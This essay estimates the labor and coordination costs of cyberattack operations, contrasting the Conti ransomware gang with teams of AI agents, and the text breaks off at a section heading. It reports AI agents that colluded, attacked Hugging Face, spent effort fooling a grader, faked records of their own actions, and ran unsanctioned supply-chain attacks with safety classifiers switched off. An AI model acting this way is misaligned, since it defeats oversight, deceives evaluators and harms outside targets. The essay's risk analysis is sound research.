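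Conti's wages were low. A manager known as Mango messaged the gang's leader, Stern, with the budget for his teams: 52 people in the main team, 16 reverse engineers, six researchers, four people gathering intelligence from public sources and three in a new team. The 81 people cost $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. Krebs on Security gives a similar range, $1,000 to $2,000 for most employees. Aaron Patrick's *Conti leaks* reports typical pay of $10,000 to $20,000 a month, ten times too high to fit Mango's budget. At 160 hours a month, $1,800 is about $11 an hour, roughly a fifth of the $52 an hour in RAND's OC4 budget. Wages this low make RAND's budget look less strange than it does at Western wages.

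Low wages also make it cheap to employ people who never attack anyone. *Managing Conti*, by Sadewo, Bright and colleagues, counts nine upper managers, nine middle managers and 81 staff in the chats, excluding affiliates and people who could not be placed. Managers were 18% of the organization, or one for every 4.5 staff. Patrick describes a study by criminologists at Deakin University that identified the functions of 104 people. They included a chief executive, three senior managers, four middle managers, six people who recruited and processed new employees and six administrators, who together made up 19% of the group. If none of those 12 recruiters and administrators were among the 18 managers in *Managing Conti*, the two groups together made up 30% of the organization.

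A small number of people accounted for much of the traffic on Jabber, the Conti gang's main chat server. The 463 names on the server could have formed almost 107,000 pairs, but not everyone talked to everyone else. The five with the most contacts were all managers, who sent bulk messages, checked on progress and collected payment details. Gray and colleagues, who counted the names, concluded that the managers seemed to be the gang's most important members.

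Ruellan and colleagues instead sorted the chats by topic, using a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. On average, 44% of a person's messages concerned business, tasks, hiring and pay, 32% were technical, and 24% mixed customer service with problem solving. The 44% overstates the share of hours spent on coordination, because managers work by writing messages, while a coder can work all day and write only three. The average also gives every person equal weight, however little they wrote. The researchers used only the Jabber chats and left out Rocket.Chat, a separate server for the gang's attack teams, which probably makes the gang look less technical than it was.

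Coordination also makes staff wait, and a headcount of managers doesn't include that lost time. Patrick quotes a junior employee, Carter, who paid for servers and internet domains. In September 2020 Carter told Stern that he had forgotten to renew a domain and had probably damaged the gang's network of hijacked computers. In November 2021 he wrote that the money had run out, with four servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals unpaid. He needed $960, and although the gang had tens of millions of dollars in income, its work was at risk until someone approved the transfer.

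A reasonable guess is that Conti spent a fifth to a third of its paid time on running itself. Some managers also did technical work, which lowers the figure, while time spent waiting raises it. The range includes the 30% that the SaferAI-led study assumes for a crew a tenth the size, but this is weak support. Ruellan and colleagues warn that Conti may be an outlier, since most research describes cybercrime groups as small and loosely organized.

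Researchers also disagree somewhat about how specialized Conti's staff were, which affects how much work they had to hand over to one another. Only six of the 137 people whom Ruellan and colleagues studied kept almost entirely to one topic. *Inside the leak* (Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy with defined leadership roles and specialized tasks. Both findings can be right, because a person with one job still has to discuss pay, schedules and other people's problems, and that talk is part of the coordination that specialization requires.

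### When coordination is part of the attack

Some of this time is useful. Max Smeets and Rebecca Slayton, who study state hacking, both regard organization as a condition of success. In *No Shortcuts* (2022), Smeets argues that a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organization that makes them work together, and that states can't make up for missing people by buying tools. Slayton argued in *International Security* in 2017 that the ease of attacking depends on the skill and organization of the people using a technology, as well as on the technology itself.

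If they are right, an OC4 team that cut its planning meetings would not gain hours of attack work and might lose the operation. Some of Conti's specialists are also hard to classify as either support or attack. Check Point Research describes testers who ran malware against security products to see whether it escaped detection, and "crypters" who rewrote it until it did. Neither group broke into anything, but the attacks depended on their work, so counting their hours as overhead would make the gang look inefficient for doing what was necessary.

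### Keeping members in line

A criminal boss also has to get people to follow orders, tell the truth and keep quiet, without contracts that a court would enforce. Some gangs ask for money up front. Experts consulted for the SaferAI-led study said that LockBit required a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates, and that getting accepted was a harder barrier than technical skill. The study also assumes that a crew needs about one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. This is the basis for its estimate of 400 attempts a year, since each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking in and then a 30% chance of payment. The six attackers don't have time for that many attempts.

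Conti had written rules and performance reviews. *A Detailed Look at the Conti Ransomware Gang* (Schneier on Security, 2022) reports that it also had shared practices for hiding members from the police. Conti deceived some of its own staff too. Gray and colleagues found that recruiters advertised on ordinary job sites and told candidates they would be testing security for large clients. Employees then asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency and who their employer was, and managers had to keep deflecting the questions. A manager who has to hide the nature of the business can't explain to a programmer what a piece of software is for, which makes the work harder to direct.

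Conti did not always follow its own rules. It had a policy against attacking healthcare, but when one of its main developers objected to an attack on a sports treatment center, the person responsible, possibly an affiliate, argued that the center had no resuscitation unit and was insured. Conti also attacked Ireland's national health service, the kind of attack that draws attention from governments. It is unclear from the chats whether managers failed to enforce the policy or abandoned it for money, though Gray and colleagues suspect it was for money.

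Jacob Shapiro's *The terrorist's dilemma* studies the same problem in violent groups. Members of a covert organization may not share their leaders' goals. They may steal, pick the wrong targets or use more violence than the leaders think useful. To prevent this, leaders have to monitor them through messages, expense reports and lists of who gets paid, all of which the police can obtain. Boing Boing (2013) summarizes an essay by Shapiro that describes groups from the IRA to al-Qaeda keeping records so detailed that the capture of a leader could bring down the whole organization. Leaders keep these records anyway because, without them, members would carry out chaotic and self-defeating attacks.

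Leaders therefore have to choose between tighter control, which makes the group easier to expose, and greater secrecy, which allows more disorder. According to a review of the book on Social Science Space (2015), Shapiro argues that the demands of secrecy normally keep such groups from operating effectively, and he treats the attacks of September 11, 2001 as the exception.

### Did control expose Conti?

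The leaked payment records fit Shapiro's argument well, because paying staff left a trail that investigators could follow. Gray and colleagues found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the chats, more than 400 of them for salaries. All but one came from Jabber, where staff asked managers for wages and expenses. The other came from Rocket.Chat, where the attack teams worked. The wallets in the leak sent $4.3 million to Gemini and $2.9 million to Binance, two cryptocurrency exchanges that check their customers' identities.

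Stern, Conti's leader, was a micromanager. Patrick reports that he wrote more to coders, developers and testers than to his senior managers, and also sent many messages to the people in charge of hiring and administration. Sadewo and colleagues found that upper managers were very active in the early period and later withdrew from routine communication, while middle managers stayed busy in most periods. Leaders who wanted to trade control for safety would do the same, though message counts don't show why these managers withdrew. The Intercept (2022) reports that Conti told its staff on 21 February 2022 that the leader had gone into hiding. The old messages still existed, however, and German police later named a suspect, saying that the leaked chats had helped identify him.

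The leaker's identity is less certain. In late February, Conti declared its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Some members sided with Ukraine, according to the security company Rapid7 (2022), and the resulting quarrel is the usual explanation for the leak of 27 February. Phipps and Nurse (2026), in *Inside ransomware groups*, write that the leaker is believed to be a disgruntled affiliate. But IAPP's *Russian intelligence-linked ransomware gang has chat logs leaked* (2022) repeats a report that an outside researcher from Ukraine had infiltrated the gang, and Gray and colleagues also attribute the leak to a Ukrainian researcher.

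The leak was a case of broken discipline only if the leaker was an insider whom the managers failed to keep loyal. If the leaker was an infiltrator, the managers failed to keep a stranger out, which calls for a different remedy. Either way, the damage was so large because Conti kept 20 months of management messages where one person could copy them. The cause of an earlier leak is clearer. In August 2021, an affiliate with a grievance published the gang's training materials and the addresses of some of its attack servers.

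The leaks are weaker evidence for Shapiro's larger claim that secrecy and control together burden a group too heavily for it to operate effectively. Gray and colleagues traced $77.9 million in likely income to Conti, against $31.2 million in wages and expenses. Rapid7 observed that the gang had resumed normal operations by 9 March 2022, ten days after its chats became public. Conti broke up within months, under pressure that included a US reward of $10 million for information on its members, but by then it had been attacking organizations for about two years.

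Conti's location probably explains much of its success. Ruellan and colleagues cite earlier research that cybercriminals form companies with offices and departments in places where they have little fear of arrest. Governments were hunting the terrorists Shapiro studied. A gang in a country with active police would have to split into cells, meet less and write less down, and would probably lose a larger share of its hours than Conti did. A figure from Conti is therefore likely to overstate the share of time that a team in hiding can spend on attacks.

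*From Conti to The Gentlemen* (Cardiet, 2026) lists later leaks from Black Basta and LockBit in 2025 and The Gentlemen in May 2026. The list can't prove that control causes exposure, because it leaves out gangs that kept no records to leak. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* describes Black Basta as widely seen as an offshoot of Conti. In early 2025, hundreds of thousands of Black Basta's internal messages became public. Apparently, people who had watched Conti break up over its leaked chat logs went on to keep logs at Black Basta. They may have been careless, or they may have seen no way to run a gang of that size without them.

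For a labor-hour estimate, the timing of these failures matters as much as their size. A group pays its managers every week, while a leak does almost no harm until it happens and may then end the group. RAND's levels describe single operations, and an OC3 operation lasts several months. By contrast, Conti's surviving chats begin in June 2020, and the affiliate's leak came 14 months later. A crew that forms for one attack and then disbands may have collected its money before anyone has a reason to betray it.

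## What does coordinating and directing AI agents cost?

When Conti wanted more capacity, its recruiters had to find people, mislead them about the job and wait for them to learn it. An attacker who wants a hundred more AI agents can start a hundred more copies of a model. Each copy has the same skills from the start, requires no wage while idle, and can send a message for the price of its tokens.

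The same arrangement has drawbacks. A model works from its context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once, so each agent has information only about its own part of the job and whatever the others have sent it. Copies with the same information are also more alike than ten professionals with different careers would be. They tend to produce the same ideas, which leads them to duplicate work. They also tend to make the same mistakes, so a copy that checks another's work may miss an error for the same reason the other made it.

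### How much faster is a bigger team?

Some steps have to follow one another, however many workers there are. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that this limits what extra processors can achieve, and the same arithmetic applies to agents. If a share *s* of the work is strictly sequential and *n* workers divide the rest evenly, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If 10% of the work has to be done sequentially, 25 agents finish about 7.4 times as fast as one agent (1 / (0.1 + 0.9/25)). Adding more agents could never make the work more than ten times as fast.

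Using a human team of 25 to finish work 7.4 times as fast is expensive, because the employer pays all 25 people although they are busy 29% of the time on average. An idle agent costs almost nothing. Amdahl's law therefore limits how soon an AI operation can finish, but has little effect on how many hours of work it can deliver.

AI agents could finish an OC3 operation quickly even if some of the work had to be done in sequence. If a tenth of the 4,800 hours of work is sequential, 25 agents working at human speed need 653 hours, or 27 days around the clock. At five times human speed, they need less than six days, while a gang of ten would take several months. Agents can't shorten waits that depend on other people, such as the wait for SolarWinds customers to install the poisoned update.

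Amdahl's law also assumes that dividing the work and joining the results are free, which they aren't.

### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The teams were organized in four ways. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers together. In the others, a coordinator assigned tasks and checked the results, the agents debated as equals, or the team combined both methods. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so a team of three had to share the computing budget that a single agent had to itself. The table shows the single agents' average success rate and the relative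 change with the best and worst kinds of team.

| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | financial analysis | 35% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (no contact) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | research on the web | 32% | +9% (debate) | −35% (no contact) |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 63% | +6% (debate) | −11% (no contact) |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks, some in security | 34% | +2% (no contact) | −19% (coordinator) |
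| SWE-bench Verified | software repairs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (no contact) |
| PlanCraft | planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (no contact) |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Performance on the financial tasks improved because the work divides easily into separate parts. One agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looks up a recipe, moves the material into place and makes the object. A team split this into three assignments, two of them unnecessary, and used up its budget on messages about the assignments.

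Hacking involves both kinds of work. Searching many programs for weaknesses probably resembles the financial tasks, while moving through a network, where each machine reveals the next, looks more like PlanCraft. Terminal-Bench is the only one of the six benchmarks with security tasks, but its results are inconclusive. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so a typical result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way.

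They also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This rule correctly predicted 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, though the corresponding term in their statistical model failed the strictest check. If the rule holds, better models will gain less from teamwork on the tasks in today's tests, and teams will help mainly with work still too hard for one agent.

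The tests were small, averaging 4,800 tokens per trial, about a five-hundredth of what AISI allows for one hacking attempt. Kim and colleagues conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too few tokens left for reasoning, but this is because the agents split a fixed budget. An attacker with enough money can give every agent a full budget.

### What the extra tokens buy

A single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Teams with a coordinator took 27.7 turns, and hybrid teams took 44.3. Success per token fell to about a third of the single agent's level in teams with a coordinator and to a fifth in hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues say they set equal token budgets, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless the budgets excluded messages between agents.

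Larger teams take even more turns. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, so each agent would average more than twice as many turns as a single agent needs for the whole task. The curve is a weak guide to the effect of team size because they fitted it to averages over differently organized teams. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

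*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar turning point for agents that build applications. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose. Total token use rose throughout, so a team of eight still used more tokens than a smaller one, but beyond that size the total grew faster than the number of agents.

This overhead costs the attacker money but doesn't directly reduce a labor-hour estimate. An AI team is credited with the hours a person would have needed, so a team that uses four times the tokens to complete the same task gets the same credit. A human gang that spends half its week in meetings, by contrast, loses half its working hours. The overhead lowers the correction factor k only when the attacker's budget runs out or the team fails at a task that a single agent would have finished.

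### How teams of agents fail

Two agents working together can do worse than one agent working alone. *CooperBench* (2026) tests this with more than 600 programming tasks from 12 software libraries. Each of two agents adds a different feature to the same code, and they can talk to each other throughout. The features are independent, but they can conflict if the agents don't agree on how to fit them in. On average, the pair's success rate was 30% lower than when one agent added both features.

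CooperBench contrasts this with human teams, which it says usually benefit from another member, though Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late software project makes it later. The result bears directly on an OC3 campaign, because somebody has to fit its 25 month-long tasks together, and CooperBench found a sizable loss when the work had only two pieces.

In the best-known study of why teams of AI agents fail, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). For a set of just over 200 records, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes 42% of failures to how people specified the system, 37% to agents working at cross purposes, and 21% to inadequate checking. Only the 37% clearly results from using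 several agents, since a single agent can also receive bad instructions or fail to check its work.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures, because capable individuals can still fail in a badly designed organization. The frameworks they studied date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact shares may not apply to newer systems.

Adding agents doesn't automatically add checking. In Kim and colleagues' tests, single agents failed on 53% of tasks. Teams whose agents didn't communicate failed on 63%, about 1.2 times as often, and teams with a coordinator failed about as often as single agents. The paper also reports that teams without communication amplified errors 17.2 times, but that figure estimates the extra work caused by failures between agents, not the rise in failed tasks.

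A coordinator can only catch the mistakes it looks for. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that estimated probabilities for markets. In one case, the other agents talked one side of the discussion out of its correct view. In another, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes failures that appear or get worse when each agent keeps its own private context, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

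Mixing different models to avoid shared mistakes had inconsistent results when Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web research tasks. With a coordinator, the mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. In debates they scored 2 points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. On this one benchmark, the weaker models' mistakes apparently outweighed the benefit of mixing models.

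### What 1,200 agents did without a manager

All of these experiments involve small teams and short tasks, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a much larger case. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart started leaving each other messages. By 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

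Nobody had planned the collaboration. An attacker who divided the work in advance might get more out of the same agents.

The agents organized quickly. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent took over the notes of a predecessor that was running out of budget, then set up several lines of work and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the message board while it was active. The agents it directed passed work on to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received tasks that traced back to this coordinator. During the attack on Hugging Face, other coordinators assigned agents to specialized "lanes."

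The agents could also change direction much faster than a gang. After one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others dropped what they were doing within hours. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for some time before the attack, and more than 90% of them took part. METR also saw no free-riding, whereas Conti had to pay its members wages for much less commitment. Agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

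METR judges that the group reached some milestones that even a single agent running for a long time probably could not have. But it finds it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

Excluding files, about 53% of the messages that METR could sort shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, 10% reported results and 5% dealt explicitly with coordination. The 5% understates the overhead, since asking for help and answering are also coordination. No agent could read every message. One agent noted that the list had grown to 14 megabytes, which is several million tokens at roughly four characters each. It set up a personal mailbox to avoid this, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, invented the same thing.

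METR does not measure how much work the agents duplicated, though the main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts." Some conflicts came from poor timing. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Another asked everyone to leave a file alone, then found that someone had changed it. Agents also predicted, on little evidence, that their machines were about to restart. At least one persuaded others to rush their plans because of restarts that never happened.

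In other cases the rules worked. When the agent responsible for a shared file stopped responding, a teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown, waited for objections and replaced the missing file. The first agent came back and thanked the teammate. CooperBench's pairs often failed in this kind of situation, so newer models may coordinate better, but a few anecdotes can't establish a success rate.

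The agents wasted the most effort because of a mistaken belief they shared. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate their flags without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have handed in their flags at once. Instead, from the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board went into fooling this nonexistent grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. The same paper could also have misled a team of people, but the agents held the belief through tens of thousands of messages, and hundreds of them based their work on it.

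The share of usable work, *a*, depends here on whose goal counts. The agents wanted a general way to cheat on the benchmark and had not found one by 13 July, so by their own standard they wasted nearly all of their effort. But someone who wanted Hugging Face's private data would have considered the same effort a success, because the agents reached private databases and code repositories a day after they first read files on the servers. METR does not estimate how long people would have needed to do this, so *k* can't be estimated from this incident.

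The attack faded after a large group of agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because some outside process ended them. The 11 agents that METR's analysis ranked as the most important coordinators were all gone by then. The remaining agents had also found little about the grader, which gave them another reason not to continue. Starting new copies would have been easy, but they would have lacked anything the old coordinators had learned and not written down.

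### Agents that refuse, misreport or exceed their orders

Unlike a human accomplice, an AI agent won't publish a gang's chats over unpaid wages, but it can still fail to follow instructions, most simply by refusing. Refusals were rare in the July incident. One agent recognized the attack on Hugging Face as malicious and stayed out, and another kept using its stolen access but would not delete or restart the company's servers. Many others noted that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

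OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, for these tests. METR thinks the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. AISI also disables such filters, according to its report on an earlier incident, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes. Labor-hour estimates from such tests therefore apply to a version of the model that most attackers can't get. Attackers who use the public version will lose some of those hours to refusals.

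Misreporting is harder for an attacker to notice. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR reviewed, agents had faked a record of their actions, so that the transcript showed one command while the system ran another. All the cases METR found were small trials, and the agents meant to deceive the automated grader rather than people. But a criminal who judges agents by the successes they report is in much the same position as that grader, and if he assigns an impossible task, he may get a convincing account of its completion.

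Agents can also do things nobody asked them to do. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks on targets outside its assignment more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it gets from someone else. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

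OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket sells protection against supply-chain attacks, so it has an interest in the more alarming result, but it reports both. How often a given model oversteps evidently depends on the situation.

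Even a modest rate of unrequested attacks can make at least one likely over a campaign. Suppose each of the 25 tasks in an OC3 operation carried the risk that AISI measured, independently of the others. The chance of completing all 25 without an unrequested attack would be about 20% with Sol and about 1 in 5,600 with Astra. Most tasks probably offer fewer opportunities for such attacks than AISI's scenario, so these figures are pessimistic. But a single unnecessary attack on widely used software may ruin an attacker who wants to stay undetected.

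It may be difficult to train this behavior away without losing something useful. In the earlier incident, agents with internet access attacked real targets during AISI's tests. SecurityBrief UK reports AISI's explanation that the agent persistently pursued the objective it had been given. An attacker wants an agent to persist when it meets an obstacle, but the same persistence also leads it to attack targets nobody specified.

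### How closely would an attacker have to watch?

A lone hacker with 120 hours of his own and 4,680 hours of credited AI work has about a minute and a half to supervise each credited hour, enough to read a summary, if he does nothing else. A gang of ten that assigned one member to supervise full-time for three months would have six minutes for each of 4,800 credited hours, but this would occupy a tenth of its staff.

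METR's investigation gives an idea of what it costs to read transcripts closely. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, or some $300 per transcript, on AI agents that analyzed the transcripts. The $400,000 is 40% of the maximum budget of an OC3 operation. Attackers could spend far less, because they only need to know whether their agents are on course, not why each one acted as it did.

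Handing supervision to more AI agents saves time but brings back the problem of shared mistakes. METR's analysis agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, missed a large amount of data for one chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. An AI supervisor with the same tendency might well approve an attack nobody requested because the agent's reasons sounded good.

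Requiring human approval before any risky step would be safer for the attacker but slower, because the agents have to wait while a person reads, thinks or sleeps. If approvals and other human decisions made up 10% of the labor, the job could be done at most ten times as fast as one person could do it, no matter how many agents he used or how fast they were. An attacker who lets his agents act without approval can finish in days, but he has to accept whatever they do.

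Supervising agents also requires records, so AI operations face the dilemma that Shapiro found in terrorist groups. The agents coordinated through messages, which METR later used to reconstruct the attack almost hour by hour. An attacker who deletes such logs can no longer check what his agents did, but keeping them preserves a fuller account of the crime than Conti's chats contained. If he rents his model, the company that runs it may also have a copy.

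## How much do errors, retries and checking add?

An attacker monitors his AI agents mainly to learn when they have gone wrong. If he notices a failed attempt at once, he loses only the tokens and time it used. But when an agent reports success, he has to check whether the report is true, and if he believes a false one, he may spend weeks on work that depends on it. Labor-hour estimates leave out nearly all of this checking and wasted effort, because evaluators credit an AI system only with the tasks it completed and check the results themselves.

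### The gap between 50% and 80% success

Requiring an AI model to be more reliable can greatly shorten the tasks it can be given. METR originally put the time horizon of GPT-5.2, an older model, at 6 hours 34 minutes for 50% success and only 55 minutes for 80%. An attacker who needed it to succeed four times in five had to give it tasks about one-seventh as long as those it completed half the time.

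Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple rule for how large this gap should be. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

p(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task and *h* is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the success rate to 80% gives *t* = *h* × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322 × *h*. For GPT-5.2 that is about 2 hours 7 minutes, more than twice the 80% horizon METR found.

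| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon if the risk were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 44 min |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 2 h 7 min |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's results. From the top row to the bottom, the 50% horizon grew 6.7-fold and the 80% horizon only 3.7-fold, though METR enlarged its task suite before it tested GPT-5.2. The method may also explain part of the widening gap between the two horizons. METR (2026) cautions that they are not independent, because it derives both from one curve with two parameters. If a model improves on very hard tasks, the curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at easy tasks.

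Requiring 80% success would delay the date in the March 2026 forecast by about a year. Starting from 55 minutes, reaching a horizon of 192 hours would take 7.7 doublings instead of 4.9, at 129 days per doubling.

In October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, agents completed 46% of tasks in the company's own research work that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the half-life model, the second figure should be about 21%, the square of the first. Agents therefore do better than the model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. Ord had already accepted this pattern in February, after a reanalysis of METR's data. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concluded that an agent's risk of failing probably falls as it gets further into a task.

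*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that such data can't support that conclusion. Some three-hour tasks are easy for a given model and others are beyond it, so averaging over them flattens the curve even if the risk within each task is constant or rising. Zhao looked for a declining risk in repeated runs of the same tasks and found no evidence of one. For five of the strongest models in METR's older data, the risk appeared to rise. In the newer data, this result disappears when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed with people. All of these findings rest on assumptions that Zhao says the data can't verify.

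The dispute affects whether an attacker should try again after a failure. Another attempt may work if the failure was bad luck, but it wastes tokens if the task is beyond the model. Zhao cites a finding that the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

### What a retry costs

If every attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the expected cost per success is *c*/*p*. *Open AI GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos on Cyber Hacking* cites an AISI example in which GPT-5.5 took about ten minutes and $1.73 to solve a task that took a human expert 12 hours. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the expected cost would be $17.30. Twelve hours of work at Conti's wages of about $11 an hour would cost about $132, so the person would be cheaper only if the model's success rate fell below about 1.3%.

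The example is a single striking success, and failed attempts often cost more because the agent keeps going until its budget runs out. Everyday use is also far more expensive: the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices. At that rate, an OC3 gang's 4,800 hours, or 600 eight-hour days, would cost $1.44 million, which is more than the gang's entire budget.

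Dividing *c* by *p* also gives too low a figure when the agent can never complete some of the tasks. Suppose, roughly as METR found for GPT-5 near its horizon, that an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. With one attempt per task, it completes half of them, an average of two attempts per success. With up to three attempts per task, it completes 62.5% of them but averages 3.1 attempts per success. Each additional success takes more than seven extra attempts. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, allowing up to three would complete 87.5% of the tasks, still at two attempts per success.

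Retries add much more work when a task is long. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive cost model, applies Ord's formula to show that an agent's cost per success grows faster than the length of the task. A task ten half-lives long succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts. If every attempt runs to the end, one success takes 10,240 half-lives of work. An attacker who splits the task into ten equal pieces and repeats each one until it succeeds needs only 20 half-lives on average. This works only if the attacker notices each failure and can go back to the last good result.

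Failed attempts, like the extra tokens that teams of agents use, use up the attacker's money and time but hardly lower the correction factor *k*. An attacker with many targets can also accept many failures. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argues in *Offense at Scale* that a lower cost per successful break-in will bring skilled attacks to small firms that expert hackers used to ignore. It gives no cost figures.

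### When a failed step ends the operation

Some steps allow no second attempt. An exploit may crash the server it was meant to take over, or a suspicious login may lead the defenders to lock every account. The chance of completing several such steps is the product of their individual success rates. An operation with twenty of them succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

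| Reliability per step | Chance that all 20 succeed at first try | Steps per finished operation if the attacker can repeat a failed step | Steps per finished operation if any failure ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 22.2 | 72.2 |
| 95% | 36% | 21.1 | 35.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 20.2 | 22.3 |

At 95% reliability, failures that the attacker can retry add about 5% to the work, while failures that end the attempt on a target add 79% and use up nearly two extra targets for each success. A ransomware gang can move on to another company, but a spy who wants one laboratory's files can't, and adding agents won't help him if the first mistake alerts the laboratory.

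One-shot failures lower *a*, the share of AI-credited hours that becomes usable attack work. At 95% reliability, 41% of the steps that agents complete belong to operations that later fail, so *a* would be at most 0.59, compared with 0.91 at 99% reliability. But a human team with the same reliability would lose the same share, and *k* would not change.

People's success rates may fall more slowly as tasks get longer, however. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Under the half-life model, they would have completed 0.4% of 12-hour tasks (Ord writes about 6%, which does not follow from his formula), but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes, or because the average mixes strong testers with weak ones, as Ord acknowledges.

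Nobody knows how long a task current agents can complete with 99% reliability. For GPT-5.2, the half-life model gives 5.7 minutes, while the type of curve METR uses, drawn through the 50% and 80% horizons, gives about 35 seconds. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well can differ 20-fold at 99% reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

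Multiplying an average per-step reliability can also mislead. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports an average reliability of 61% per step and projects 33% success over 20 steps. Raising 0.61 to the 20th power gives about 1 in 20,000, so the projection presumably averages over agents or tasks with very different reliabilities. The study also finds that the risk of failure rises as a task goes on, and recommends planning for a lower success rate than it projects.

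Agents can also ruin an attempt through carelessness. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, ended their own sessions in 2 of 27 trials because the command they used to stop another program also matched their own. An evaluator can restart the trial, but an intruder who makes this mistake on a victim's machine may lose their only access to it.

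### Buying reliability with tokens

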